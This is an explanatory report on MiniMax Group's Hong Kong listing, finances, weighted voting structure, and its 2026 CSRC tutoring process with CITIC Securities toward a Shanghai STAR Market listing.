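# MiniMax's May 2026 tutoring filing and its path to a Shanghai STAR Market listing

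## MiniMax, its Hong Kong listing and the Chinese share markets (to May 2026)

MiniMax Group Inc. is an artificial intelligence company headquartered in Shanghai and incorporated in the Cayman Islands. It develops foundation models, which are large general-purpose AI systems, and earns money from them through its own consumer apps and by charging other businesses for access. Its shares have traded on the Hong Kong Stock Exchange since 9 January 2026. On 29 May 2026 it signed an agreement with CITIC Securities, a Chinese securities firm, starting "tutoring" (*fudao*), the compulsory stage before an initial public offering (IPO) in mainland China. It aims to list on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies.

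For most of their history, the mainland exchanges did not list companies like MiniMax, which loses money, has a foreign parent and concentrates voting power in its founder. The STAR Market, which opened in 2019, admits such companies if they meet certain conditions.

### The company

Yan Junjie founded MiniMax after more than six years at SenseTime, a Chinese AI company listed in Hong Kong, where he held posts including vice president. According to MiniMax's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Yan, aged 36, is chairman, chief executive and chief technology officer. Yun Yeyi, the president, also came from SenseTime, and the company counts her as its second founder. MiniMax had 415 full-time employees at the end of 2025.

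Sources differ on when MiniMax was founded. The World Economic Forum's company profile, *MiniMax*, and Liu's (2025) *China's MiniMax to Become Fastest AI Firm to Go Public* give December 2021, while Liao's (2025) *Chinese AI Developer MiniMax Launches Hong Kong IPO, Targets Jan. 9 Debut* gives 2022. The dates mark different events. The Cayman parent was established on 30 June 2021 and its main Shanghai subsidiary on 3 November. The first outside investors had signed by 2 December, and research began in January 2022, when the company says its operations began.

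MiniMax builds models for text, video, speech and music. Its main text models are the M series. M1 came out in June 2025, M2 in October and M2.5 in February 2026. The later ones are designed mainly for writing software and running "agents", programs that carry out a task in many steps without a person directing each one. The company's best-known apps are Talkie and its Chinese counterpart Xingye, where people talk to virtual characters, and Hailuo AI, which makes videos from text or a picture. Businesses and developers can use the same models through the Open Platform, mostly paying by use.

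By the end of 2025 MiniMax counted more than 236 million users. That total covers every registered account and every device on which someone has activated an app since launch, so it overstates the current audience. For the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax reported an average of 27.6 million monthly active users for its apps and about 1.8 million paying users.

In September 2025 a group of American film studios, including Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery, sued MiniMax in California, alleging that its Hailuo AI app reproduces their characters. MiniMax denies the claims. It calculated that damages could reach US$75 million if the studios won on every point, but called that outcome extremely remote.

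Between 2021 and August 2025, MiniMax raised about US$1.56 billion from private investors in seven rounds. The price per share rose from US$1.69 in the first round to US$15.14 in the last, which valued the company at US$4.24 billion. The backers include the internet groups Alibaba and Tencent, the game developer miHoYo and the venture capital firm IDG. Maples Group, an adviser on the Hong Kong listing, also names Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Alibaba also supplies cloud services to MiniMax, which may buy up to US$115 million of them in 2026 under an agreement of December 2025. That limit is well above MiniMax's total revenue for 2025.

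### The 2025 accounts

Revenue for 2025 was US$79.04 million, up 158.9% from 2024. Consumer apps earned US$53.1 million (67.2%), and the Open Platform and other services for businesses earned US$26.0 million (32.8%). In the first half of 2026, the business side became the larger source, with 63.4% of revenue, according to *MiniMax更新IPO辅导备案进展* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial portal Eastmoney. Customers outside mainland China accounted for 73.0% of sales in 2025, an unusual share for a company seeking a mainland listing.

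Most of MiniMax's consumer revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from two products. Talkie/Xingye earned US$18.8 million, more than half of it from advertising. Hailuo AI earned US$17.5 million, mostly from subscriptions, after earning nothing in the same months of 2024.

Gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service, rose from 12.2% to 25.4%. MiniMax reported a net loss of US$1.87 billion under international accounting standards and an "adjusted" loss of US$251 million, which it calculates by adding back three items.

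| US$ thousand | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reported net loss | 465,238 | 1,871,617 |
| Less: fair value loss on financial liabilities | 214,172 | 1,589,850 |
| Less: share-based pay | 6,823 | 24,031 |
| Less: listing expenses | – | 6,880 |
| Adjusted net loss | 244,243 | 250,856 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from how MiniMax accounted for its early investors' stakes. Before the IPO, these investors held convertible redeemable preferred shares, which turn into ordinary shares when the company lists. Until then, holders can make the company buy the shares back in certain circumstances. Because MiniMax might have had to pay, it recorded the preferred shares as a debt, which it had to restate regularly at their current value. Whenever the company became more valuable, the debt grew, and MiniMax recorded the increase as a loss even though no cash left the company.

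This loss was US$313 million for the first nine months of 2025 and US$1.59 billion for the full year, so about four-fifths of it arose in the final quarter, as the Hong Kong listing approached. Because of the same debt, MiniMax's liabilities exceeded its assets by US$2.65 billion at the end of the year, even though it held US$1.05 billion in cash and financial investments. When MiniMax listed, the preferred shares converted into ordinary shares and the debt became equity.

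The adjusted loss is the better guide to what the business consumes, although it excludes pay in shares and options, which is a real cost of employing people. It barely changed between 2024 and 2025, even though sales grew. Research and development spending rose by a third to US$252.8 million, more than three times revenue, but MiniMax cut its selling and distribution costs from US$87.0 million to US$51.9 million and earned more gross profit.

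### The Hong Kong offering

MiniMax could not pass the ordinary financial tests for Hong Kong's main board, so it listed under Chapter 18C of the exchange's rules, a route for "specialist technology" companies at an early commercial stage.

MiniMax opened the offer on 31 December 2025 with 25,389,220 shares at HK$151 to HK$165 each. Fourteen cornerstone investors, who commit to buying shares before the public offer begins, had already subscribed for about HK$2.7 billion, Liao reported. They included Alibaba. Because demand was strong, the company planned to stop taking institutional orders a day early and charge the top price, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Law's *MiniMax Plans to Price IPO at the Top* (2026). The final price was HK$165.

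Published figures for the money raised run from HK$3.8 billion to HK$5.3 billion. They describe different stages of an offer that grew twice:

- The HK$3.8 billion in Liao's article was a forecast of net proceeds, made before MiniMax had fixed the price or enlarged the offer.
- An option to increase the size of the offer then took it to 29,197,600 shares. At HK$165 each these come to HK$4.82 billion gross, the amount behind the headline of Davis Polk's *MiniMax Group HK$4.8 billion IPO*, a notice from the company's law firm. After costs, HK$4.60 billion remained.
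- The over-allotment option, a usual device that lets underwriters call for extra shares when demand is high, added 4,379,640 shares. These brought in HK$723 million gross and HK$697 million net.

The exchange filings thus settle the matter. MiniMax sold 33,577,240 shares for HK$5.54 billion and received HK$5.29 billion after costs.

MiniMax has assigned 90% of the net proceeds to research and development and 10% to working capital and general purposes, and it expects to spend all of it before the end of 2030. Half of the total, HK$2.65 billion, is for computing infrastructure to develop its models. Another 20% is for hiring and training model researchers, and 20% is for developing the apps. These plans matter for a second listing because MiniMax will have to explain to mainland regulators what it needs more money for.

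Several large holders agreed to a lock-up, a period in which they cannot sell their shares. The lock-up for Yan and Yun lasts until 8 January 2027. The listing rules imposed a lock-up until 8 July 2026 on the shares that miHoYo and IDG hold as early specialist investors.

### The share price to 29 May 2026

The shares closed their first day at HK$345, up 109%. Caproasia's *China AI Startup MiniMax Hong Kong IPO Share Price Increased +109%* (2026) put the company's market value that evening at US$13.5 billion, more than three times its valuation in the last private round five months earlier.

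The price kept rising into March, when it peaked at HK$1,330, eight times the issue price. Eastmoney attributes the last part of the rise to enthusiasm for "lobster" stocks. "Lobster" is the Chinese nickname for OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, and MiniMax's models were popular with people who build such agents. The small supply of shares probably contributed too, since moderate buying can move a price a long way when few shares are available to trade. The offering had covered only about a tenth of the company's shares, nearly half of those had gone to cornerstone investors, and the founders could not sell.

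On 29 May, the day of the agreement with CITIC Securities, the share price was HK$840, 37% below the peak but still five times what investors had paid in January. Based on the number of shares in issue in April, that price valued MiniMax at about HK$263 billion, more than 400 times its 2025 revenue. MiniMax therefore began its mainland application when new shares would have been expensive for buyers, and it could have raised a given sum by issuing fewer of them.

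### Class A and Class B shares

MiniMax has weighted voting rights. Each Class A share has one vote and each Class B share has ten, but the two classes otherwise carry the same rights. Only Class A shares trade in Hong Kong, where the stock's short name, MINIMAX-W, ends in W to alert buyers to the unequal votes.

In April 2026 MiniMax had 232,532,774 Class A shares and 81,102,534 Class B shares. The founders hold all the Class B shares through their own companies and trusts. Yan has 74,102,534 and Yun has 7,000,000. Counting some Class A shares as well, MiniMax calculates that Yan has 25.22% of the company and 71.49% of the votes, and that Yun has 3.45% and 7.07%.

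Alibaba owns 39.7 million Class A shares, about 12.6% of the company, but these give it less than 4% of the votes. Yan controls the company. Alibaba, miHoYo, IDG and Tencent are minority investors, and Liu was mistaken in describing them as the controlling shareholders.

Every share carries only one vote on five matters: changes to the company's constitution, changes to the rights of a class of shares, the appointment or removal of independent directors, the appointment or removal of auditors, and voluntary winding-up. Yan has only about a quarter of the votes on these matters and so needs other shareholders' support to change the constitution. The extra votes lapse if the holder dies, leaves the board or transfers the shares, with narrow exceptions. These arrangements follow Hong Kong's rules, and the STAR Market has its own rules on unequal voting rights.

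### A-shares, H-shares and red-chip companies

The name for a Chinese company's shares depends on where they trade and which country's law governs the company. A-shares trade in yuan on a mainland exchange, in Shanghai, Shenzhen or Beijing. H-shares trade in Hong Kong but are issued by mainland companies formed under Chinese company law. A company with both has an "A+H" listing. Both kinds of share are stakes in the same legal entity, but their prices can differ because China's controls on moving money across its border separate the two markets.

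The Shanghai Stock Exchange opened the STAR Market (Science and Technology Innovation Board), where A-shares trade, in July 2019 to encourage technology companies to list in mainland China instead of New York or Hong Kong. It was the first mainland board to accept companies that had not yet made a profit. It also introduced a system in which the exchange reviews an application and the China Securities Regulatory Commission (CSRC), the national regulator, then decides whether to register the offering. Because the companies are riskier, individuals need at least 500,000 yuan in assets and two years' trading experience to buy shares there directly.

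A red-chip company has its main business in mainland China but is incorporated elsewhere. Traders in Hong Kong often reserve the term for state-controlled companies, but mainland regulators also use it for private ones. Alibaba and Tencent, for example, are both incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Founders have favoured this arrangement because foreign venture funds know Cayman law well and because it simplifies listing outside the mainland.

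MiniMax fits this description, with a Cayman parent that owns operating subsidiaries in Shanghai, Beijing, Singapore and Hong Kong. Until June 2025 the parent controlled one of the Shanghai subsidiaries through contracts rather than ownership, because Chinese law limits foreigners to 50% of businesses that hold certain internet licences. Before applying to list in Hong Kong, MiniMax ended those contracts and bought the subsidiary outright. Two companies that Yan controls now hold the licences and provide services to MiniMax for a fee of up to US$4.0 million in 2026. The change removed one complication from any later mainland application, but it left MiniMax dependent on services it buys from its chairman's companies.

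The press often uses the term "A+H listing" loosely for MiniMax's plan. The term fits Zhipu, a Beijing rival that listed in Hong Kong one day before MiniMax and is also heading for the STAR Market, because Zhipu is a mainland company and its Hong Kong shares are H-shares. MiniMax's Hong Kong shares are shares in a Cayman company, and any it sold in Shanghai would be too. MiniMax's announcement calls the planned shares "RMB Shares", after the Chinese currency, the renminbi. Its "Class A" shares are the ones that already trade in Hong Kong and are unrelated to A-shares. As a red-chip company, MiniMax must also satisfy entry conditions in Shanghai that a mainland company such as Zhipu does not face.

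## The tutoring agreement and filing of 29 May 2026

MiniMax's mainland application began with two documents. The first, filed with the Shanghai office of the CSRC on Friday 29 May, records that tutoring has begun. The second, an announcement to Hong Kong investors dated Sunday 31 May, commits MiniMax to very little.

### From the signing to the first day of trading

On 28 May Yan Junjie appeared at a briefing held by the State Council Information Office, the Chinese government's press office. A reporter asked when MiniMax would become profitable. Yan answered that the industry still had to focus on developing faster, according to China Daily's *MiniMax prepares for A-share launch*. In a media interview the same week, Yun Yeyi said annual recurring revenue (current income projected over a full year) had more than doubled in two months.

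MiniMax and CITIC Securities signed the tutoring agreement on Friday, 29 May 2026. Liu (2026), in *MiniMax Plunges as Chinese ‘AI Tiger’ Readies Secondary Listing in Shanghai*, reported from the regulator's website that the CSRC's Shanghai office received the papers the same day. MiniMax's shares rose 0.4% in Hong Kong to close at HK$840.

The CSRC made the agreement public on Saturday 30 May, and the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn had a story about it by 12:55 that day. Zhang wrote in *AI firm MiniMax prepares for mainland China listing after shares surge* that the exchange was still unconfirmed but was generally expected to be the STAR Market. MiniMax named the STAR Market in the Hong Kong announcement on Sunday evening.

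The Hong Kong exchange was closed all weekend, so nobody could trade there between the CSRC's disclosure and the company's own. Monday 1 June was the first day investors could act on either. MiniMax released a new model, M3, the same day.

English-language reports of these events use "listing guidance", "counselling" and "tutoring" as translations of *fudao*. A Reuters report carried by The Standard used "tutoring agreement".

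### The filing report

The company under tutoring is MiniMax Group Inc., the Cayman parent, not one of its Shanghai subsidiaries. CITIC's later progress reports describe the work as tutoring for an initial public offering and listing, and their title doesn't name a board.

Taibo's *MiniMax receives IPO guidance* (2026) quotes the filing report's passage on ownership, which identifies Alpha EXP Limited as the controlling shareholder. Alpha EXP holds 62,593,180 Class B shares, which make up 19.96% of the share capital and carry 59.98% of the votes.

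At first sight this conflicts with the 71.49% of the votes that MiniMax attributes to Yan. The two figures count different things. Alpha EXP is one of several vehicles that hold Yan's shares, and behind it stands a trust that he set up for himself. In its Hong Kong listing document, MiniMax added the vehicles together, while the filing report picks out the single shareholder with the most votes. The share count of April 2026 reproduces both percentages:

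| Holding | Shares | Share of capital | Share of votes |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Alpha EXP (Class B) | 62,593,180 | 19.96% | 59.98% |
| Yan's other vehicles (Class B) | 11,509,354 | 3.67% | 11.03% |
| Yan's other vehicles (Class A) | 5,000,000 | 1.59% | 0.48% |
| Yan in total | 79,102,534 | 25.22% | 71.49% |

The filing does not indicate any change in who controls MiniMax. Alpha EXP holds less than a fifth of the shares but alone has a majority of the votes on ordinary business.

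Eastmoney reported in October that CITIC Securities' second progress report named two other advisers, the Beijing law firm Tongshang and the accountants EY. EY's Hong Kong firm already audits MiniMax, according to the company's *2025年度報告* (2026), the Chinese edition of its annual report. Tongshang also worked on the Hong Kong IPO, but Maples Group lists Jingtian & Gongcheng as MiniMax's mainland counsel for that offering.

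MiniMax committed to tutoring when it signed the agreement. During tutoring, CITIC examines and trains the company under the regulator's supervision. The agreement did not require MiniMax to sell any shares, and the CSRC's publication of the filing was not approval of an offering.

### The Hong Kong announcement

MiniMax published *擬發行人民幣股份的初步建議* ("preliminary proposal for the proposed issue of RMB shares", 2026) under the Hong Kong rules on inside information, which is information that the market does not yet have and that would probably move the share price materially. The company therefore treated the plan as important to investors even though little about it was settled.

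The board had resolved only to "explore" a preliminary proposal to issue RMB Shares, and exploring it might include signing agreements with professional advisers and consulting regulators. MiniMax then disclosed that it had already hired advisers and signed a tutoring agreement. Bamboo Works' *Meitu does resources* describes the hiring as still to come, which misses the one firm step in the document.

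The advisers' stated task was to advise on whether MiniMax met the conditions for a STAR Market listing, so its eligibility was still unsettled at the end of May. The Shanghai exchange did not publish its guideline for AI model companies with little revenue until 17 June.

MiniMax defined RMB Shares as ordinary shares that investors in China would subscribe for in yuan and that would trade in yuan on the STAR Market. Under this definition, the company would issue new shares and receive the money, rather than only list its existing shares on a second exchange. The definition does not specify the class of the shares, although a public offering of ten-vote shares would make little sense for a founder who controls the company through them.

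The announcement does not give the number of shares, their price, the amount to be raised, how the money would be used or a timetable. It also does not name CITIC Securities or give the date of the agreement, so readers had to find those details on the CSRC's website.

A share issue would depend on market conditions and on approvals, which MiniMax said might be needed from the CSRC, the Hong Kong and Shanghai exchanges, and China Securities Depository and Clearing, which keeps the register of mainland shareholdings. Any specific plan, and its expected timing, would need further approval from the board, shareholders in a general meeting, or both. MiniMax warned that the proposal could change and that the issue might never happen.

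Yan has enough votes to pass an ordinary resolution, which needs a simple majority. But other shareholders could block the listing if it required changes to the company's constitution, because Yan's extra votes do not count on such changes. The announcement does not specify which resolutions shareholders would have to pass.

Lin's *MiniMax explores Star Market listing after Hong Kong debut* kept close to this wording and called the plan early-stage, while much of the other coverage treated the listing as a settled aim. By mid-June MiniMax had still not disclosed how much it wanted to raise, as Shanghai Securities News' *科创板第五套标准扩围至大模型企业，智谱、MiniMax“回A”有望提速* noted, whereas Zhipu had set a ceiling of 15 billion yuan.

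### Motives in the press

MiniMax gave almost no reason for the plan. It wrote only that it had kept assessing the capital markets since its Hong Kong listing, including a listing on the STAR Market. Journalists and commentators filled the gap:

- Liu wrote that the company wanted to maximise its valuation, its flexibility in raising money and the reach of its brand.
- Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026) pointed to computing costs, continuing losses and the hope of a higher valuation at home.
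- Taibo also cited the need for money, and put the usual premium of A-shares over Hong Kong shares at 30% to 40%.
- TMTPost's *从港股千元股到备战科创板* (2026), a commentary, added pressure from early investors who want to sell.
- Eastmoney's *MiniMax启动A股IPO进程 将推动本土AI板块估值体系重构* (2026) went furthest from the company's own statement, with a headline predicting that the move would change how the mainland market values AI companies in general.

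Several of these motives are plausible. A company that spends three times its revenue on research will probably need more capital. The early investors' wish to sell is a weaker explanation, because MiniMax already trades in Hong Kong, where they can sell once their lock-ups end. MiniMax also announced no arrangement for moving existing shares to Shanghai. TMTPost was more careful about the status of the plan than about the motives behind it, and treated the announcement as serious preparation for a listing that was not yet certain.

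### The fall of 1 June

MiniMax's shares opened higher on Monday but closed at HK$708, down 15.71% from Friday. The fall cut the company's market value by about HK$41 billion, to HK$222 billion. The shares fell another 5.72% on Tuesday, according to DoNews' *四年亏近27亿美元，2000亿AI巨头回A却被“泼冷水”* (2026). The "cold water" in the headline refers to the market's response to the listing plan, and Liu's report also linked the fall to the plan.

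The order of events gives some support to this reading, since Monday was the first chance to trade on the news. The higher opening counts against it. Investors had had the CSRC's disclosure since Saturday and the company's announcement since Sunday evening, but the shares still opened above Friday's price. The plan could still have caused the later fall, particularly if large holders waited for enough buyers before selling, but something that happened during the day could equally have caused it.

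Fear of dilution is the obvious way to connect the plan with the fall. When a company issues new shares, each existing share becomes a smaller part of the whole. But the company also receives cash, so existing holders lose value only if the new shares sell for less than they are worth. Starting from Friday's price, the value of a share after an issue would be

840 × (1 + *kp*) / (1 + *k*)

where *k* is the number of new shares as a fraction of the existing ones, and *p* is the issue price as a fraction of HK$840. Suppose MiniMax issued 10% more shares at a 20% discount. The result is about HK$825, a fall of less than 2%. To bring the value down to HK$708 by dilution alone, MiniMax would have to give away new shares equal to nearly 19% of its capital for nothing. And if Shanghai investors paid a premium, as Taibo expected, existing holders would gain.

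Dilution in this arithmetical sense therefore cannot explain the fall, but investors may have disliked what the plan implied. A company that prepares to raise money again within five months of its IPO may be spending faster than they had assumed, or its managers may think the shares are expensive. Either suspicion could lower the price by far more than 2%, whatever the size of the share issue.

The release of M3 may also explain the fall in the share price. MiniMax presented M3 as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters others can download, for coding, agents and long documents. Wallstreetcn reported the release at 15:29, about half an hour before continuous trading ended in Hong Kong, so M3 came out by then, possibly while the price was falling. Its pricing may have disappointed investors. According to an AI-generated digest beside Caixin's article, MiniMax charged more for M3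 than Chinese rivals such as DeepSeek did for their models, though less than the leading American developers. But Shanghai Securities News reported in mid-June that M3 had scored among the world's best on several independent tests. If investors sold because they thought the model was weak, they made that judgment within hours of its release.

Others compared MiniMax with Zhipu. Caixin's digest puts Zhipu's market value on 29 May at HK$880 billion, more than three times MiniMax's, and Zhipu had begun tutoring for its own STAR Market listing a month earlier. On Monday night Wallstreetcn asked in a headline what was wrong with MiniMax while Zhipu soared. But the gap already existed on Friday, when MiniMax's shares rose slightly, so the comparison is hard to treat as a separate cause of the sudden fall. Investors would also have needed a new reason to prefer Zhipu, which either M3 or the share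 plan could have given them.

Other factors may also have affected the share price. Taibo expected large swings in early July, when the first lock-ups were due to end, and some holders may have sold before then. The shares were also due to join the Hang Seng Tech Index after the close on 5 June, which should have brought in buyers because funds that track the index must own its members. With so few MiniMax shares free to trade, any of these factors could have had an outsized effect.

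The closing price reflects the combined effect of all this. To isolate one event, analysts usually subtract the movement of the wider market and of similar companies, then attribute what remains to the news. This works only when the company has one piece of news that day, and MiniMax had at least two on 1 June. Comparing minute-by-minute prices with the exact time of M3's release would help. A steep fall before the release would rule out the model as its cause, while a steep fall just after it would make the share plan a less likely cause.

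## What the tutoring stage requires and how far MiniMax has got

The agreement of 29 May began MiniMax's tutoring stage, in which CITIC Securities must bring the company's governance, accounting and internal controls up to the standard of a mainland listed company. CITIC must also teach the people who run and own MiniMax what mainland law will require of them. The CSRC's Shanghai office then checks whether CITIC has done this work. By mid-October 2026 MiniMax had been in tutoring for longer than the usual minimum, and CITIC was starting to prepare for the check.

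### The CSRC's tutoring rule

Tutoring is part of the mainland's sponsorship system, in which a securities firm, the sponsor, recommends a company for listing and answers to the regulator for the quality of the application. According to the CSRC's note on its April 2021 draft tutoring rule, the sponsor tutors the company before recommending it, and the CSRC office in the company's home region then reviews the tutoring for acceptance.

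Before 2021 the CSRC had set only general principles for tutoring, and each regional office supervised it in its own way. According to the CSRC's explanatory note to the final version, the new rule was meant partly to make supervision consistent, so that companies and securities firms would know what to expect. The CSRC also wanted to give securities firms more responsibility, and it was preparing to extend the registration system, which began on the STAR Market, to the whole mainland market.

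The final rule, the CSRC's *首次公开发行股票并上市辅导监管规定* (2021) ("provisions on the supervision of tutoring for initial public offerings and listings"), has 27 articles. The CSRC reissued it on 15 March 2024, effective the same day, in a one-sentence notice, *中国证券监督管理委员会公告〔2024〕2号* (2024). Huabao Securities' *全链条从严监管，旨在提升投资者获得感* (2024), a research note on the policies announced that day, describes the new version as a revision. Those policies tightened supervision of listed companies, securities firms and the CSRC's own staff, and included a new rule on on-site inspections of IPO applicants.

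The time limits and procedures described here come from the 2021 text, and the 2024 revision may have changed some of them. The dates of MiniMax's second progress report fit the 2021 reporting schedule, which suggests this part of the rule is still in force.

### Who takes part

CITIC must tutor MiniMax's directors, supervisors and senior managers, every shareholder with at least 5% of the shares, and the person who ultimately controls the company. Supervisors sit on a separate oversight board, which mainland companies have traditionally had and Cayman companies usually lack. If a large shareholder is itself a company or a fund, CITIC must tutor its legal representative or the individual who manages it. CITIC had to give the Shanghai office a list of all these people when it filed.

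The 5% threshold applies to shares, not votes, which matters because MiniMax has weighted voting rights. Alibaba's representative has to take part because Alibaba holds more than 5% of the shares, even though its share of the votes is not above that level. Yun Yeyi has more than 5% of the votes but not of the shares, so the rule covers Yun as president instead. Yan Junjie would be on the list as chairman, chief executive and controller.

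A company based abroad comes under the CSRC office for the place where it has its main mainland business or its mainland securities department. The Shanghai office can therefore supervise the tutoring of a company incorporated in the Cayman Islands. Companies that plan to issue depositary receipts, which are certificates representing shares held elsewhere, follow the same procedure, so MiniMax would have needed tutoring even if it had chosen to issue them instead of shares.

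CITIC's team must include at least two sponsor representatives, the individually qualified bankers who take charge of an application. MiniMax's lawyers, Tongshang, and its accountants, EY, have to cooperate with them.

### What CITIC has to teach and repair

As part of the tutoring, CITIC has to make sure that the people on its list know the laws on issuing shares and running a listed company, and that they understand their duties to disclose information and keep their promises to investors. It must also explain how the mainland's boards differ, including what kind of company each is meant for. The CSRC also intends the tutoring to instil an awareness of honesty, self-discipline and the rule of law.

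In the rest of the tutoring, CITIC examines MiniMax's governance, accounting and internal controls, and presses the company to correct any shortcomings. If CITIC found, for instance, that managers were approving contracts without the signatures required by company procedures, it would have to get the practice changed and record the change.

The securities firm and the company set the content, methods, timetable and fee for the tutoring in their agreement. The CSRC does not prescribe a syllabus or a number of teaching hours. A plan might start with company and securities law, move on to accounting and internal controls, and finish with governance and disclosure. The agreement may also let the company leave if the securities firm loses its sponsorship licence or has it suspended.

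MiniMax already had a board, published accounts and disclosure duties as a Hong Kong-listed company when tutoring began. That should have shortened some of the work, but the 2021 tutoring rules don't exempt companies listed elsewhere. CITIC still has to cover the mainland rules, which differ from Hong Kong's, and examine the company from the beginning.

### Deadlines and reports

The securities firm has five working days from signing the agreement to file with the regional CSRC office. It submits the agreement, the list of people, a filing report, proof of its team's qualifications and a statement that it has approved the project internally. The office has five working days from receiving complete papers to register the filing. It then publishes the names of the company and the securities firm, the filing date and the status of the tutoring.

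Tutoring starts the day the office completes the registration and ends the day the securities firm submits complete papers for acceptance. It should last at least three months "in principle", which leaves room for exceptions. There is no maximum, so after that the length depends mostly on how quickly the company and its advisers can get ready.

While tutoring continues, the securities firm has to update its progress report within 15 days of the end of each calendar quarter. If the filing date falls less than 30 days before a quarter ends, the firm may cover those first weeks in the next report. A firm that misses the deadline more than twice is treated as having withdrawn the filing. If the firm and the company end their tutoring agreement, the firm must withdraw the filing within five working days.

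If the company changes securities firms, the new firm can accept its predecessor's work in writing and file again, and the tutoring period then counts as continuous.

### The acceptance check

CITIC can't apply for acceptance as soon as the lessons are over. It must first take the planned IPO through its own internal review, in which people at the securities firm decide whether the project is fit to go forward. It then submits:

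- a final tutoring report, which covers the main work, the problems CITIC found and how far the company has corrected them
- the record of the internal review and an explanation of the points it raised
- financial statements and audit reports for the last three years and the latest part-year
- the prospectus, in the version that the internal review approved
- CITIC's working papers from the tutoring
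- preliminary opinions from the lawyers and accountants on problems that came up.

This is much of what an IPO application needs. An application submitted in late 2026 would need accounts for 2023, 2024, 2025 and part of 2026. Hong Kong does not require companies to have their half-year accounts audited, so the part-year 2026 accounts could mean extra work for EY.

The Shanghai office checks whether CITIC carried out its tutoring plan and got the company to put its governance, accounting and controls in order. It also checks whether the people on the list learned their legal duties and understand the STAR Market. Officials read the documents, visit the company and inspect some or all of CITIC's working papers. They can interview the controller, directors, senior managers and core technical staff, and could question Yan in most of these roles.

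The office may also set a test on the securities market for the people who took part. It cannot charge for the test and has to keep the format simple. Anyone already qualified as an independent director or board secretary can ask to skip it.

The office has 20 working days from receiving complete papers to finish the acceptance procedure, not counting the time CITIC spends supplying missing documents or correcting its work. If CITIC has failed to get the company into order or has not been diligent, the office can require corrections, but only once, and it must give reasons. If CITIC can't finish the corrections within six months, or if either side refuses to cooperate, the office ends the procedure.

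### What the result means

A successful check ends with a letter confirming that the acceptance work is complete. The office assesses how CITIC carried out the tutoring and how well it worked. Under the CSRC's rule, the office makes no substantive judgment on whether the company meets the conditions for listing.

The hardest questions for MiniMax are whether it satisfies the STAR Market's tests for a business with large losses and whether its ten-vote shares are acceptable there. The exchange and the CSRC consider these questions only after MiniMax has applied. The Shanghai office does not decide them, nor does it judge whether the shares would be a good investment.

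A company can pass acceptance and start the next stage even if the office still sees problems in the securities firm's work. When the office issues the letter, it passes those problems to the body that reviews the IPO application and to the CSRC office that supervises the firm, and both are supposed to give them special attention.

The result is valid for 12 months. MiniMax would have to submit its IPO application within that time but could complete the listing later. If it missed the deadline, it would have to go through tutoring and acceptance again. The company could use the year to wait for better market conditions. Until it applied, CITIC would have to tell the Shanghai office promptly about any event that might affect the result.

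If MiniMax decided after acceptance to list on a different mainland board, CITIC would have to tutor the company on how the boards differ and submit new papers for another check. The three-month minimum would not apply to this extra tutoring.

### MiniMax's first progress report

CITIC and MiniMax filed their agreement the day they signed it, although they had five working days to do so. The Shanghai office also accepted the filing on 29 May, according to a 21st Century Business Herald story on Eastmoney. The three-month minimum, counted from that date, ended on 29 August.

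CITIC's first progress report was due by 15 July because the filing came 32 days before the end of the second quarter. If the office had registered the filing on Monday 1 June, with only 29 days left, CITIC could have covered June in its October report instead.

The second report covers the period from 10 July, which implies that the first covered only about six weeks, from the start of tutoring to 9 July. A report on so short a period could hardly have shown much about MiniMax's readiness. The October report is better evidence of what the tutoring involved.

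### The second progress report

CITIC's second report covers 10 July to 13 October 2026. According to a Jiemian News story on Eastmoney, CITIC carried out full due diligence in that period, examining MiniMax's business, finances and legal position in detail. It also held group lessons and kept in regular contact with MiniMax and the other advisers. It pressed the company to set clear business goals and draw up workable plans for the money it would raise and for other investments.

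The plans for the money raised are the most informative item, because MiniMax had given no purpose for the Shanghai issue in May. CITIC's work on them shows that preparation had moved beyond the general idea of a listing, but coverage of the report includes no figure or list of projects. It is also unclear whether MiniMax had finished the plans or was still discussing them.

CITIC found that MiniMax had set up an internal governance structure and management rules but could still improve how it carried them out. CITIC promised to use its due diligence findings to keep reviewing the company's governance, propose corrections and make sure that MiniMax followed its internal controls.

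This criticism is mild and vague. It concerns practice, since CITIC did not report that any necessary rules were missing. A mainland reviewer would probably want to examine some of MiniMax's arrangements, such as its contracts with Yan's companies and with Alibaba, but nothing in the published finding connects the criticism with either set of contracts. It could equally refer to routine matters such as record-keeping or approval procedures.

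In the next stage, CITIC planned to keep working with Tongshang and EY to raise the standard of MiniMax's operations further and prepare for acceptance.

The timetable so far, set against the 2021 text, looks like this:

| Step | Requirement | MiniMax |
|---|---|---|
| Filing | Within 5 working days of signing | Same day, 29 May |
| Minimum length | 3 months in principle | Reached on 29 August |
| First progress report | By 15 July | Period ended about 9 July, judging by the start of the next |
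| Second progress report | By 15 October | Period ended 13 October; in the press by 15 October |
| Third progress report | By 15 January 2027 if tutoring continues | Not yet due in early December |
| Acceptance | 20 working days from complete papers | Preparation planned for the stage after 13 October |

When the second period closed, MiniMax had been in tutoring about six weeks longer than the three-month minimum. That doesn't indicate a problem, since companies may take longer. Zhipu, which had started about a month earlier, had completed its tutoring by mid-October, according to the 21st Century Business Herald.

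### Was tutoring in its second half by October?

The same newspaper inferred that MiniMax's tutoring had entered its second half because CITIC mentioned preparing for acceptance. CITIC itself described the next tasks but did not estimate how much of the work was done or when it would finish.

Tutoring ends when CITIC submits complete acceptance papers, and nobody outside the project could know when that will be. On 13 October tutoring had lasted 137 days, so the claim that it was past the halfway point is literally true only if CITIC submits those papers before 27 February 2027.

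The newspaper may have meant that MiniMax had finished more than half of the work. There is some support for that reading, since the minimum period had passed and CITIC had carried out full due diligence. A securities firm also has little reason to mention preparing for acceptance, the last step of the stage, while the basic examination of the company is still in its early part.

But CITIC's submission must include a prospectus that has passed CITIC's internal review, and a prospectus has to describe the company's strategy and how it plans to use the proceeds. CITIC had spent the summer and early autumn pressing MiniMax to define both, and it still saw room to improve governance. Unless much of the drafting was already under way, several months of work could have remained.

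The report is therefore good evidence that MiniMax was still pursuing the listing in October and had moved closer to acceptance, but weak evidence for any particular finishing date. "Second half" refers only to tutoring, and the exchange had not begun reviewing the IPO.

### Status after 13 October

The latest firm evidence on the tutoring comes from two articles, dated 15 and 16 October, about the second report. At that point MiniMax was still in tutoring and had not yet reached acceptance.

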